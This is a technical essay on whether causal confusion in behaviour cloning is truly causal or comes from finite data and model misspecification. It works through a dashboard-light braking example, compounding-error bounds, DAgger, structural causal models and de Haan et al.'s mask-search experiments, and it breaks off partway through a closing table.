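# Is causal misidentification in behaviour cloning a causal problem, or one of finite data and model misspecification?

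## Behaviour cloning, feedback and confounding

Behaviour cloning trains a controller to imitate an expert, often a human driver or robot operator. A computer records what the expert observes and does during a task, and engineers fit a model that predicts the action from the observation. The fitted model is a policy, meaning a rule that takes an observation and returns an action, and it then acts in the expert's place. The method dates back to at least 1964 and is still widely used. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning a language model on a stronger model's transcripts as the same procedure, with the same weakness.

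A cloned policy can predict the expert's actions well on recordings outside its training set and still fail when it acts. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) argues that such policies misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) replies that the failure comes from finite data or from a model that cannot represent the expert. Following the dispute requires a little learning theory and a little causal inference.

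### Fitting the expert's actions

Write $s$ for an observation, $a$ for the expert's action and $D$ for the recorded pairs. Behaviour cloning picks, from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the one with the smallest average loss on the recordings:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\ell(\pi(s), a)]$$

The simplest loss $\ell$ is 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 when the two agree. Its average on demonstrations outside the training set is the held-out error, $\varepsilon$. In practice engineers minimise a smoother loss, such as squared error for steering angles or logarithmic loss for discrete choices. Whichever loss they use, the recordings fix the inputs, and the policy only has to output an action for each one.

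Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs look like training inputs. This holds for a program that reads X-rays, because the program has no influence on which patient comes next. A driving policy does influence its later inputs, because braking now changes what the camera sees a moment later. Ross and Bagnell (2010) began their analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* with this effect, which is called feedback. It usually results in covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs while the correct answer for each input stays the same.

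### The braking example

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem using a car whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A simplified version is small enough to work out by hand.

At each time step an obstacle is either present or absent, and between steps it switches with probability 0.01, whatever the car does. The expert brakes exactly when the obstacle is present. The light is on if the car braked on the previous step. So while the expert drives, the light shows whether the obstacle was present one step ago, which matches whether it is present now 99% of the time. In the long run the obstacle is present half the time, and the four combinations of obstacle and light occur as follows.

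| Obstacle | Light | Expert's action | Share of steps, expert driving | Share of steps, "copy the light" driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | on | brake | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| absent | off | do not brake | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| present | off | brake | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| absent | on | do not brake | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Consider the rule "copy the light": brake if and only if the light is on. On the expert's recordings it errs only in the two rare rows, so its held-out error is 0.005 + 0.005, or 1%. Now let it drive. The light shows the car's previous action, and that action is now the policy's own. If the policy brakes at the first step, the light comes on, so it brakes again, and it never stops. If it starts without braking, it never brakes at all. Meanwhile the obstacle comes and goes, and in the long run the policy is wrong half the time. (The last column averages over many runs, half of them stuck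 on the brake and half stuck off it.)

The rule "follow the obstacle" is right in every row, so its error is zero however often each row occurs, and when used to drive, it reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly.

So a gap of one percentage point on the recordings becomes a gap of about fifty points on the road. The expert did not change, because the third column holds for both drivers. Only the frequencies changed, so this is a pure case of covariate shift.

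### How errors accumulate

How bad can this get in general? Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound. If the policy's average error *on the states the expert visits* is $\varepsilon$, then

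$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same kind of states as the expert, so the probability that it makes any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake it may be in a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum cost on every remaining step, at most $T$ in total. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

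Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, and one of the cases they cite is a sequence predictor that receives the previous correct output in training and has to rely on its own previous output in use. They give its expected number of mistakes as

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

"Copy the light" is the same predictor in a car. If the light starts out as the expert would have left it, the formula applies with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

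| Steps $T$ | Mistakes if the held-out rate carried over ($T\varepsilon$) | Expected mistakes of "copy the light" | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

The number of mistakes grows roughly as $T^2\varepsilon/2$ over short runs and approaches half of all steps over long ones. On long runs the bound stops being informative because it exceeds the number of steps, for example allowing 10,000 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

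A second theorem in the same paper instead measures the average error, $\varepsilon$, *on the states the learner itself visits*. If a single wrong action, with the expert in control from then on, never adds more than $u$ to the total cost, the learner's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time and adds up the extra cost, which is at most $u$ for each disagreement. If cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is 1 and the bound is $T\varepsilon$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as when a car goes into a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then no better than the first.

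The two bounds use $\varepsilon$ for different quantities, which are easy to confuse. Spencer and colleagues attribute the $T^2\varepsilon$ theorem to Ross and colleagues but average the error over the learner's states, whereas the original averages it over the expert's. Their version is still true, but when cost counts disagreements, an average error of $\varepsilon$ on the learner's own states means exactly $T\varepsilon$ mistakes, so there is no compounding left to bound. The original is alarming because it starts from held-out error, which an engineer can measure before deployment. The slip does not affect their own theorem on cloning, which averages over the demonstrations and accounts for how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert does.

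### DAgger

To use the better bound one needs low error on the learner's own states, and nobody knows in advance which states those will be. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, finds them by letting the learner drive:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy, perhaps with the expert taking some of the actions in early rounds, and record the states it visits.
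3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the labelled states to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

In the braking example, one round is enough to expose the bad rule. When "copy the light" controls the car, the obstacle and the light disagree on about half the steps, and the expert labels all of them. If there is as much new data as old, "copy the light" is now wrong on about a quarter of the combined set, while "follow the obstacle" is still wrong on none of it.

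For the general case, Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy in $\Pi$ achieves on the states gathered over all $N$ rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited samples in each round. The usual summary, that DAgger turns $T^2\varepsilon$ into $T\varepsilon$, slightly overstates the result, because $\varepsilon_N$ includes loss on states that poor early policies reached and may well exceed the held-out error of plain cloning.

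DAgger requires an expert who stays available during training. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, because a human must name the right action quickly without being in control of the vehicle. It is less of a problem when the expert is a program. Li and colleagues used a DAgger-style method to train small language models as software engineers, with a larger model supplying the labels. Their 8-billion-parameter student resolved 29.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, 3.6 percentage points more than the best competing method. Because that method also trained on the student's own states, the difference does not measure how much performance cloning loses to covariate shift.

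Quadratic growth is the worst case for a policy when only its held-out error is known, and cloning can do better under further assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume throughout that the candidate set $\Pi$ contains the expert's rule, and they train with the logarithmic loss. If the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, the extra cost of cloning from $n$ recorded runs is of order $T\log|\Pi|/n$, which is linear in $T$. The proof bounds the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole run, and with one shared rule that chance need not grow with the length of the run. If the expert acts at random, the dependence on $T$ can be quadratic again.

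### Seeing and doing

Learning theory describes the failure of "copy the light" without mentioning causes. The causal description starts instead from the observation that the light has no effect on the expert.

A structural causal model makes such statements exact. As Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the model consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and from background noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. With $O_t$ for the obstacle at step $t$, $A_t$ for the action and $L_t$ for the light, each either 0 or 1, the braking example under the expert is

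$$O_t = O_{t-1} \oplus S_t, \qquad A_t = O_t, \qquad L_t = A_{t-1}$$

where $S_t$ is 1 with probability 0.01 and $\oplus$ means "flip if $S_t$ is 1".

Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal diagram. The part that matters here is a single chain of arrows:

$$L_t \leftarrow A_{t-1} \leftarrow O_{t-1} \rightarrow O_t \rightarrow A_t$$

The earlier obstacle made the expert brake, which turned on the light. The earlier obstacle is also why there is an obstacle now, which makes the expert brake again. The graph has no arrow from $L_t$ to $A_t$.

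An intervention, written $do(x)$, replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the diagram, this removes every arrow into that variable. The observational conditional $P(a \mid x)$ is the distribution of the expert's action when $x$ occurs naturally, while the interventional conditional $P(a \mid do(x))$ is its distribution when someone sets $x$ from outside.

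The two conditionals are far apart for the light. When the light happens to be on, the expert brakes with probability 0.495/0.5, or 0.99. If a mechanic wires the light permanently on, the expert still watches the road and brakes with probability 0.5. The variables $x$ and $a$ are unconfounded when the two conditionals agree, a criterion that Spencer and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here they disagree because of a confounder, the earlier obstacle, which is a common cause of the light and the present action and makes them correlate although neither causes the other.

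Sometimes one can compute the interventional answer without intervening. A back-door path between $x$ and $a$ is one that begins with an arrow pointing into $x$, as the chain above does for the light. Suppose a set of variables $Z$ contains no effects of $x$ and blocks every such path. (On a path like this one, holding any variable in the middle fixed blocks it; where two arrows meet head to head the rule is reversed.) Then, as *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference* (2012) sets out,

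$$P(a \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(a \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Adjusting for the current obstacle $O_t$ is enough in the braking example. With the light on, the expert brakes with probability 1 if an obstacle is present and 0 if it is absent. Each case has probability 0.5, so the weighted sum is 0.5. This matches the result of the mechanic's experiment but uses only recordings of normal driving.

This works because the recordings include the obstacle. If the only variable that could block the path is missing from the data, the adjustment is impossible, a case that *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) draws as $X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$ with $U$ unobserved. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the missing variable makes the worse treatment look better. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else.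 Age also affects recovery but is not recorded. With one choice of their free parameter, the records show that none of the patients on treatment 0 recover, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. Yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40%, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

### Support, realizability and consistency

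Three further terms carry much of the argument between the two camps.

Demonstrations have full support when every combination of inputs occurs in them with positive probability. The braking example has full support because all four rows have positive probability, but obstacle and light disagree on only about ten of every 1,000 recorded steps. The adjustment formula also needs those steps, because recordings with no case of a lit light and an empty road don't determine how the expert behaves in that case.

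Realizability means that the candidate set $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. The example is realizable if $\Pi$ consists of "copy the light", "follow the obstacle" and "always brake", but not if "follow the obstacle", the expert's policy, is removed. The opposite of realizability is model misspecification. Some authors also count a policy as misspecified when it lacks an input that the expert used, while others treat that as a separate, causal problem.

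An estimate is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grows without limit. For cloning, the right answer is the distribution of the expert's actions at each input. Consistency does not guarantee the right answer from any particular recording, however long. In the braking example, a consistent policy's action converges to the expert's in all four rows as the recording grows, including the two that make up one step in a hundred.

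## The claim that cloned policies misidentify causes

The dashboard light is one case of an argument that de Haan and colleagues make about cloned policies in general. It has five premises:

1. The previous state and the previous action influence every current input, so an input with no influence on the expert's action can still correlate with it in the recordings.
2. A policy can rely on such an input and still have a low held-out error, because the correlation also holds in recordings outside the training set.
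3. In deployment, the policy's own actions produce the next inputs, and the correlation breaks.
4. To stay right when that happens, a policy needs the interventional conditional $P(a \mid do(x))$.
5. Getting $P(a \mid do(x))$ right requires the right causal graph, meaning the right list of inputs that cause the expert's action.

Behaviour cloning fits the observational conditional distribution of expert actions without using a causal graph. De Haan and colleagues conclude that cloned policies are prone to causal misidentification, "the phenomenon whereby cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions", and that the solution is to work out the causal graph.

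That definition builds an explanation into the name. A neural network makes no claims about causes, so the workable reading of "misidentifying" is that the policy's action changes when a nuisance variable changes and the other inputs stay fixed, and that the policy fails because of this. De Haan and colleagues mostly use a simpler symptom, that a policy with more inputs performs worse than one with fewer. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) paraphrases the symptom as more data leading to worse performance, which is easy to misread because the claim is about an extra input at every step, such as the light, not extra demonstrations.

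The learner in this argument sees everything the expert sees but does not know which of those inputs the expert used. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) distinguish this case from one where the expert reacts to something the learner cannot observe, such as honking that a camera does not pick up.

### Why nuisance variables look useful

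Let $X^t = (X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t)$ be the inputs at step $t$ and $A^t$ the expert's action. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the pair $Z^t = (X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$ has an arrow to every current input, and an unknown subset of those inputs have arrows to $A^t$. They call $Z^t$ a confounder because it links nuisance variables to the action, as the earlier obstacle links the light to braking. Spencer and colleagues reject the label because the learner can observe $Z^t$.

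The first premise is stronger than necessary. The argument only requires that some nuisance variables contain information about the past, and control tasks have many of these. Good actions tend to change smoothly over time, so any input that reveals the last action is a good predictor of the next one.

The second premise changed between versions. In a 2018 workshop paper, de Haan and colleagues wrote that correlates in the demonstrations are "impossible to distinguish from true causes". In the final version, they changed this to "usually very difficult". The change matters a lot for the dispute with Spencer and colleagues, because no amount of recorded driving would help if correlates and causes were indistinguishable. In the braking example, they can be told apart at about ten steps in every thousand.

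The workshop paper also distinguishes the failure from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and then does badly on new samples from the same source. A causally confused policy does well on such samples.

A policy can use the real cause and still fail in this way. The rule "brake if there is an obstacle or the light is on" is wrong only when the road is empty and the light is on, so its held-out error is 0.5%, half that of "copy the light". But after it first brakes, it keeps braking, as "copy the light" does, so its long-run error in deployment is also about 50%.

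### Does robustness require the causal graph?

De Haan and colleagues treat any change in the inputs as an intervention that sets them from outside. A policy that gives $P(a \mid do(x))$ correctly for every $x$ is then right whatever inputs it receives, so they describe correct interventional answers as sufficient for robustness. Premise 4 requires that such answers also be necessary, which is true only if the policy must handle every conceivable change, or be "maximally robust" in their phrase.

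A policy can drive well without having the correct causal graph, because it only has to be right in the situations it brings about. Suppose the inputs also include whether the wipers are on, the expert ignores them, and only the driver can switch them on. A policy that brakes for the obstacle but also brakes whenever the wipers are on has the wrong graph, but it still drives perfectly if it never switches them on.

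For premise 5 they give a proof. Take the expert's causal model, with graph $G^*$, and a learner's model, with graph $\hat{G}$. The two graphs can differ only in which inputs have an arrow into the action. Assume the models agree on every interventional question:

$$P_{G^*}(a \mid do(x)) = P_{\hat{G}}(a \mid do(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } a$$

Their Proposition 1 is that the graphs are then the same, provided that the models are faithful. A model is faithful when its variables have no independences beyond those that its graph implies. The proof goes as follows:

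- Set all the inputs from outside, each at random. This cuts their links to the past and to each other.
- An input without an arrow into the action is now independent of the action. By faithfulness, an input with an arrow is not.
- The independent inputs are therefore exactly the ones without arrows. Since the two models agree on how the action responds to every setting, they have the same independent inputs, and so the same graph.

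Faithfulness excludes some possible experts, such as one who acts when exactly one of two switches is on. If fair coin flips set the switches, the action is independent of each switch taken alone, so the proof would count both as non-causes even though both cause the action. But the result also holds under the weaker assumption that a graph has an arrow from an input to the action only if changing that input changes the distribution of the action for at least one setting of the other inputs. Proposition 1 is then close to a truism, because two rules that give the same answer for every combination of inputs must depend on the same inputs.

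The proposition is sound, but it proves that correct interventional answers imply the correct graph. The case against cloning requires a reason to think that cloning gives wrong interventional answers, and the proof doesn't provide one, because it involves no data or training procedure. Its contrapositive does imply that a policy with the wrong graph, such as "copy the light", gets some interventional question wrong. But it doesn't establish whether a training run will produce "copy the light" or "follow the obstacle".

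A policy can have the right causal graph and still choose the wrong actions. One that brakes when the road is clear and drives on when there is an obstacle depends only on the obstacle, as the expert does, but is wrong every time.

### Trying to find the causes from recordings alone

Causal discovery algorithms try to find the causes without intervening. The best known, the PC algorithm, runs a series of independence tests on recorded data and keeps the graphs that fit the results. For the graph described above, de Haan and colleagues derive a simple test: an input $X_i^t$ causes the action if and only if it still carries information about $A^t$ given the previous state and action, $Z^t$.

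They tried the test on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The expert acts on the car's position and velocity. The learner also receives the previous action, which is the nuisance variable. The table gives the mutual information between each input and the expert's action, meaning the number of bits saved in describing one if you know the other.

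| Input | Role | Information about the action (bits) | The same, given $Z^t$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Velocity | cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | nuisance | 0.654 | 0.027 |

On its own, the previous action is nearly as informative about the expert's action as velocity is, and much more informative than position. Given $Z^t$, all three provide almost no information, so by this test none of the inputs would count as a cause of the expert's action.

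This happens because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous position, velocity and action exactly determine the current position and velocity, so the current values add no further information. The recordings therefore contain independences that the graph does not imply, which violates faithfulness. Proposition 1 can avoid this problem because its proof sets the inputs from outside, which removes their dependence on the past. De Haan and colleagues expect the same problem in many realistic tasks. A camera image includes parts that never change, such as the frame of the car, and a robot with a fixed goal receives the same goal at every step.

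The previous action is part of $Z^t$, so its true value in the last column is zero and the 0.027 is estimation error. That error is larger than the figures for both real causes, so the small numbers in this column are not worth interpreting.

In the braking example, the test gives the right answer, but its result for the light is right only by luck. The obstacle switches at random one step in a hundred, so even when the past is known, the current obstacle provides about 0.08 bits of information about the action. The light provides none because it is a copy of the previous action, so the test would rule it out as a cause even if the expert did react to it.

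De Haan and colleagues conclude from the MountainCar result that finding the causes requires active intervention. This seems too strong. Their test conditions on the past, but one could instead condition on the other *current* inputs and check whether the previous action helps predict the expert's action once the current position and velocity are known. In their released code, the expert receives only position and velocity, so with enough data and enough variety in it, the previous action would not help.

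Results in the workshop paper also suggest this. De Haan and colleagues trained a model to score every possible graph using recordings alone. MountainCar has three inputs and therefore eight graphs. The true graph came second, behind the one in which all three inputs are causes, and came first when they added a preference for graphs with fewer causes. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and 16,384 graphs. The true graph ranked 743rd, behind graphs that included previous actions. So the recordings contained information about the causes, but on Hopper far too little to identify the true graph.

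### Experiments with the previous action added

The main evidence comes from five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. An expert trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations for each. De Haan and colleagues trained two cloned policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One received the previous action, as extra numbers among its inputs or, in the Atari games, as a small symbol on the screen. The other received random noise in place of those numbers or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen. The noise is a sensible control because it rules out the possibility that adding any inputs, whatever their content, hurts performance.

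With the original inputs, reward rose towards the expert's level as the number of demonstrations grew. With the previous action added, the policy either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or did not reach it. The largest training sets had 5,000 samples for MountainCar, 300,000 for Hopper and 800,000 for the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues report in their May 2019 preprint that adding the previous action as a symbol cut the reward from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro.

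Held-out performance did not reveal this. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one that could not, and the workshop paper reports the same for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) later found, also on Pong with the previous action added, that accuracy on held-out demonstrations did not track the game score. Choosing between policies by held-out loss would sometimes have meant picking the worse one.

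De Haan and colleagues report near-zero validation error for all of the policies. Their plots don't quite support this. In the preprint, the scale for training loss on MountainCar runs from 0 to 0.10, while the marks on the scale for held-out loss run from 0.25 to 1.25. A MountainCar policy that gave each of its three actions equal probability would have a loss of 1.10. For Pong, the marks on the held-out scale run from 0.50 to 1.75.

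These losses are logarithmic, so a few confident mistakes could have raised them even if the policies usually picked the expert's action. But the policies fitted the held-out data much less well than the training data. One reason may be that the released MountainCar code, by default, trains on only 300 samples and goes through them 1,000 times. Too little data is therefore a possible explanation, and more demonstrations did close the gap on some tasks.

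It is also unclear how natural the test is. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the experimenters explicitly added the nuisance variable in these environments. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of de Haan and colleagues asked whether the lesson was just to avoid adding previous actions to the inputs. In the final paper, de Haan and colleagues reasonably reply that real problems often come without a clean set of "original" inputs. For example, a camera in a car records the dashboard unless someone thinks to cover it. For evidence outside their own test tasks, they rely on earlier driving studies in which policies with access to the past drove worse.

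### Searching for the right inputs

If the trouble is a wrong list of causes, the obvious remedy is to try out different lists. De Haan and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Break the observation into separate factors. For MountainCar and Hopper the inputs already are separate. For the Atari games they train a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and, ideally, puts a different feature of the scene into each. They use 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.
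2. Write each candidate graph as a mask $G$, a string of $n$ zeros and ones in which a 1 means that the input is a cause. There are $2^n$ masks.
3. Train a single network $f_\phi$ for all the masks together. For each training example, draw a mask at random, set the inputs marked 0 to zero, and predict the expert's action from the rest. The network also receives the mask, so the quantity to minimise is $\mathbb{E}_G[\ell(f_\phi([X \odot G,\, G]),\, A)]$, where $\odot$ multiplies the inputs by the mask entry by entry.
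4. Search for the best mask, using either episode returns or expert queries.

To search by returns, they draw a mask, run the corresponding policy for one episode and record its total reward. They then fit a linear model that predicts a mask's reward as a constant plus the weights of the inputs it keeps. They draw the next mask $G$ with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w, G\rangle$, where $\langle w, G\rangle$ is the sum of the kept inputs' weights. At the end, they keep every input with a positive weight. The linear model makes the search feasible, because 30 inputs have about a billion masks but only 30 weights.

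The expert-query search runs a mixture of all the masked policies and selects the states where the policies disagree most. Disagreement is the average divergence between each policy's action probabilities and those of the mixture. The expert then gives the right action for each selected state, and each mask is scored by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers. This needs fewer answers than DAgger because they are used only to choose among existing policies, whereas DAgger uses them to retrain the policy.

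The braking example has four masks. Suppose the trained network copies the light whenever the mask keeps it. Then the network is right 100% of the time with the mask that keeps only the obstacle, and 50% of the time with each of the other three. On average, keeping the obstacle raises the score by 25 points and keeping the light lowers it by 25, so the search correctly drops the light.

Now suppose instead that the network has learned to follow the obstacle whenever the obstacle is in its input. Both masks with the obstacle score 100%, both without it score 50%, and the weight of the light is zero. The returns then carry no information about whether the light is a cause. So the search by returns selects inputs that lead to good driving, without observing how the expert responds to an intervention, and one would expect it to work whether the underlying fault is causal or statistical.

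It did work on the two simpler tasks, MountainCar and Hopper. On both, the search by returns found exactly the true causes, and reward came close to that of a policy trained on the original inputs. The search by expert queries also found the true causes but closed only part of the gap in reward. The table compares the amounts of interaction. Its figures for the mask search are the longest runs in the published plots.

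| Method | MountainCar | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Mask search, episode returns | 25 episodes | 100 episodes |
| Mask search, expert queries | 18 queries | 140 queries |
| DAgger, for similar reward | hundreds of queries | tens of thousands of queries |
| GAIL | not tested | about 1,500 episodes |

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the policy act and trains it until a second network can hardly distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL needed far more episodes than the mask search, but adding the previous action to the inputs made no significant difference to its training curve. De Haan and colleagues conclude that causal confusion is not an issue for GAIL.

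A second reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper suggested that GAIL succeeds because a policy that relies on the wrong cause ends up in different states from the expert, and the second network detects this. GAIL does not try to find the causes of the expert's actions. On this task at least, it was enough to compare behaviour in the states that the policy reaches, which is also where DAgger collects its labels. Premises 4 and 5 may still describe a fully robust policy, but a training method can avoid the failure without first working out the causal graph.

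On the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance, and the search by returns had mixed but mostly good results. The rewards below come from the preprint by de Haan and colleagues and are for policies that act on the compressed images. "Dropout" is the same multi-mask network with every input switched on.

| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No previous action | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
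| Previous action added | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Previous action added, mask search | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Previous action added, dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

The search recovered nearly all of the lost reward in Pong and about half in Enduro. In UpNDown it did better than the policy that never saw the previous action. The Pong result was checked by replacing the features the search had discarded with random values and redrawing the frame. The symbol for the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

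### Where the remedy stops working

Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward, since two quite different policies may both play well. Another reviewer raised practical doubts about both forms of search. People may find it hard to say what they would do in a situation shown out of context, and running half-trained policies to score them can be dangerous outside a simulator.

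The method also depends on having separate factors to mask, because a mask cannot separate causes from nuisance variables that are combined in the same number. De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to the three MountainCar inputs, so that each number the learner received mixed position, velocity and previous action. With 30 episodes, the search by returns reached a reward of −145, compared with −137 on the unrotated inputs. With 20 expert queries, the difference was larger, at −165 compared with −140.

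Camera images make this harder. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports that, without interaction with the environment, the mask method performed weakly in most of the Atari games with the previous action added, possibly because separate factors are difficult to learn from images. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for causes into a robot policy that doesn't need separate factors. The policy's image encoder produces 153,600 numbers per observation, so trying every mask is infeasible.

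Pfrommer and colleagues need neither expert queries nor rewards, although they still need separate factors. They randomise the starting state of each demonstration. They then keep an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically dependent on both that input and the expert's actions soon afterwards, and mask the rest. Because nothing earlier determines the first step, this avoids the problem that made the passive test fail on MountainCar. They prove that under certain assumptions the procedure never masks a true cause, though it can leave some nuisance variables in.

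None of this has produced a general fix. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still describe causal confusion as a standing hazard that requires either a separate fix for each known instance or expensive expert queries. They add a new instance, in which a small network learns to correct a large robot model's actions from moments when a human operator takes over. They prove that if the small network receives the large model's action as an input and can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, because the small network can cancel the large model's contribution. When they withheld that input, the success rate on a real socket-insertion task rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

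Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and argue that no amount of data would remove the shortcut. But the solution the shortcut leads to is the operator's own action, which is the right answer. On their account, the problem is that a lightweight network cannot learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers, which sounds much more like a shortage of data and capacity than a mistake about causes.

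## The argument that cloning is consistent when everything is observed

Spencer and colleagues reply to de Haan and colleagues in a few paragraphs of a longer paper on covariate shift. Their argument has four steps:

1. The alleged confounder is the previous state and action, $Z^t$, and the learner can observe it.
2. Inputs and action are confounded only if $P(a \mid x)$ and $P(a \mid do(x))$ differ. When the learner observes everything, the two agree.
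3. With unlimited data and full support, maximum likelihood (cloning with the logarithmic loss) converges to $P(a \mid x)$.
4. So if a cloned policy fails, either it had too little data or its candidate set does not contain the expert.

They conclude that the failure is "not a causal issue". If they are right, the interventional conditional that de Haan and colleagues say a robust policy needs is the same function as the observational one, so cloning already has the right target.

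### From observing the confounder to having no confounding

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a recorded variable can still confound the relationship between the policy's inputs and the action.

Suppose the driver in the braking example keeps braking for one extra step after the obstacle has gone, and the policy's only input is whether there is an obstacle now. The previous obstacle is part of $Z^t$ and is in the recordings. In normal driving, 1% of the steps with a clear road come just after a step with an obstacle, so the driver brakes on 1% of them. If someone clears the road at a random moment, the driver brakes 50% of the time. The input and the action are therefore confounded, although nothing is missing from the data. Adding the previous obstacle to the policy's inputs solves the problem.

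The argument therefore depends on the premise that the policy's *inputs* include every cause of the expert's action. This is true in the graph that de Haan and colleagues draw, where only current inputs have arrows into the action. Spencer and colleagues can take the premise from their opponents, and the conclusion follows from it.

To derive it, write $X$ for the whole input vector and $X_{pa}$ for the inputs that cause the action (its "parents" in the graph). The expert's action is

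$$A = f(X_{pa}, E)$$

where $E$ is everything else that affects the action, such as a slip of the foot. Assume that $E$ is independent of $X$. Then, for any input $x$ that occurs in the demonstrations,

$$P(a \mid x) = P(f(x_{pa}, E) = a \mid X = x) = P(f(x_{pa}, E) = a) = P(a \mid do(x))$$

The middle step uses the independence of $E$. The last step holds because setting the inputs from outside changes neither $f$ nor $E$.

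The back-door rule gives the same answer. Any path that ends with an arrow into the action passes through one of the action's causes. These causes are all inputs, so conditioning on the whole input vector holds them fixed and blocks the path. A path could also reach the action through one of its effects, which come later. To get back to a current input, such a path must contain a later variable where two arrows meet head to head. That variable blocks the path as long as the conditioning set contains no later variables.

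Since $f$ depends only on $x_{pa}$, the true $P(a \mid x)$ does not change when the light changes and the obstacle stays the same. A learner that fits $P(a \mid x)$ correctly therefore ignores the light, even if nothing identifies it as a nuisance variable. This contradicts the claim that one first has to find the causal graph.

The assumption that $E$ is independent of $X$ is stronger than it looks. A driver's momentary slips don't violate it. But if the driver is drowsy for a whole trip, the drowsiness affects both the earlier braking, which controls the light, and the present braking. Drowsiness is then a hidden common cause, and $E$ is no longer independent of $X$.

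In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) use the board game Go as an example where the learner sees what the demonstrator saw. The program AlphaGo first trained on recorded games by Go masters, and the board has no hidden information. Even this is an idealisation, because a master may play differently against a familiar opponent, and that familiarity would affect both the position on the board and the next move.

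### Two uses of "confounded"

Whether the braking example contains confounding depends on which inputs one asks about.

| Condition | Probability of braking when it occurs naturally | Probability of braking when someone sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Light off | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Obstacle present, light on | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacle present, light off | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacle absent, light on | 0 | 0 |
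| Obstacle absent, light off | 0 | 0 |

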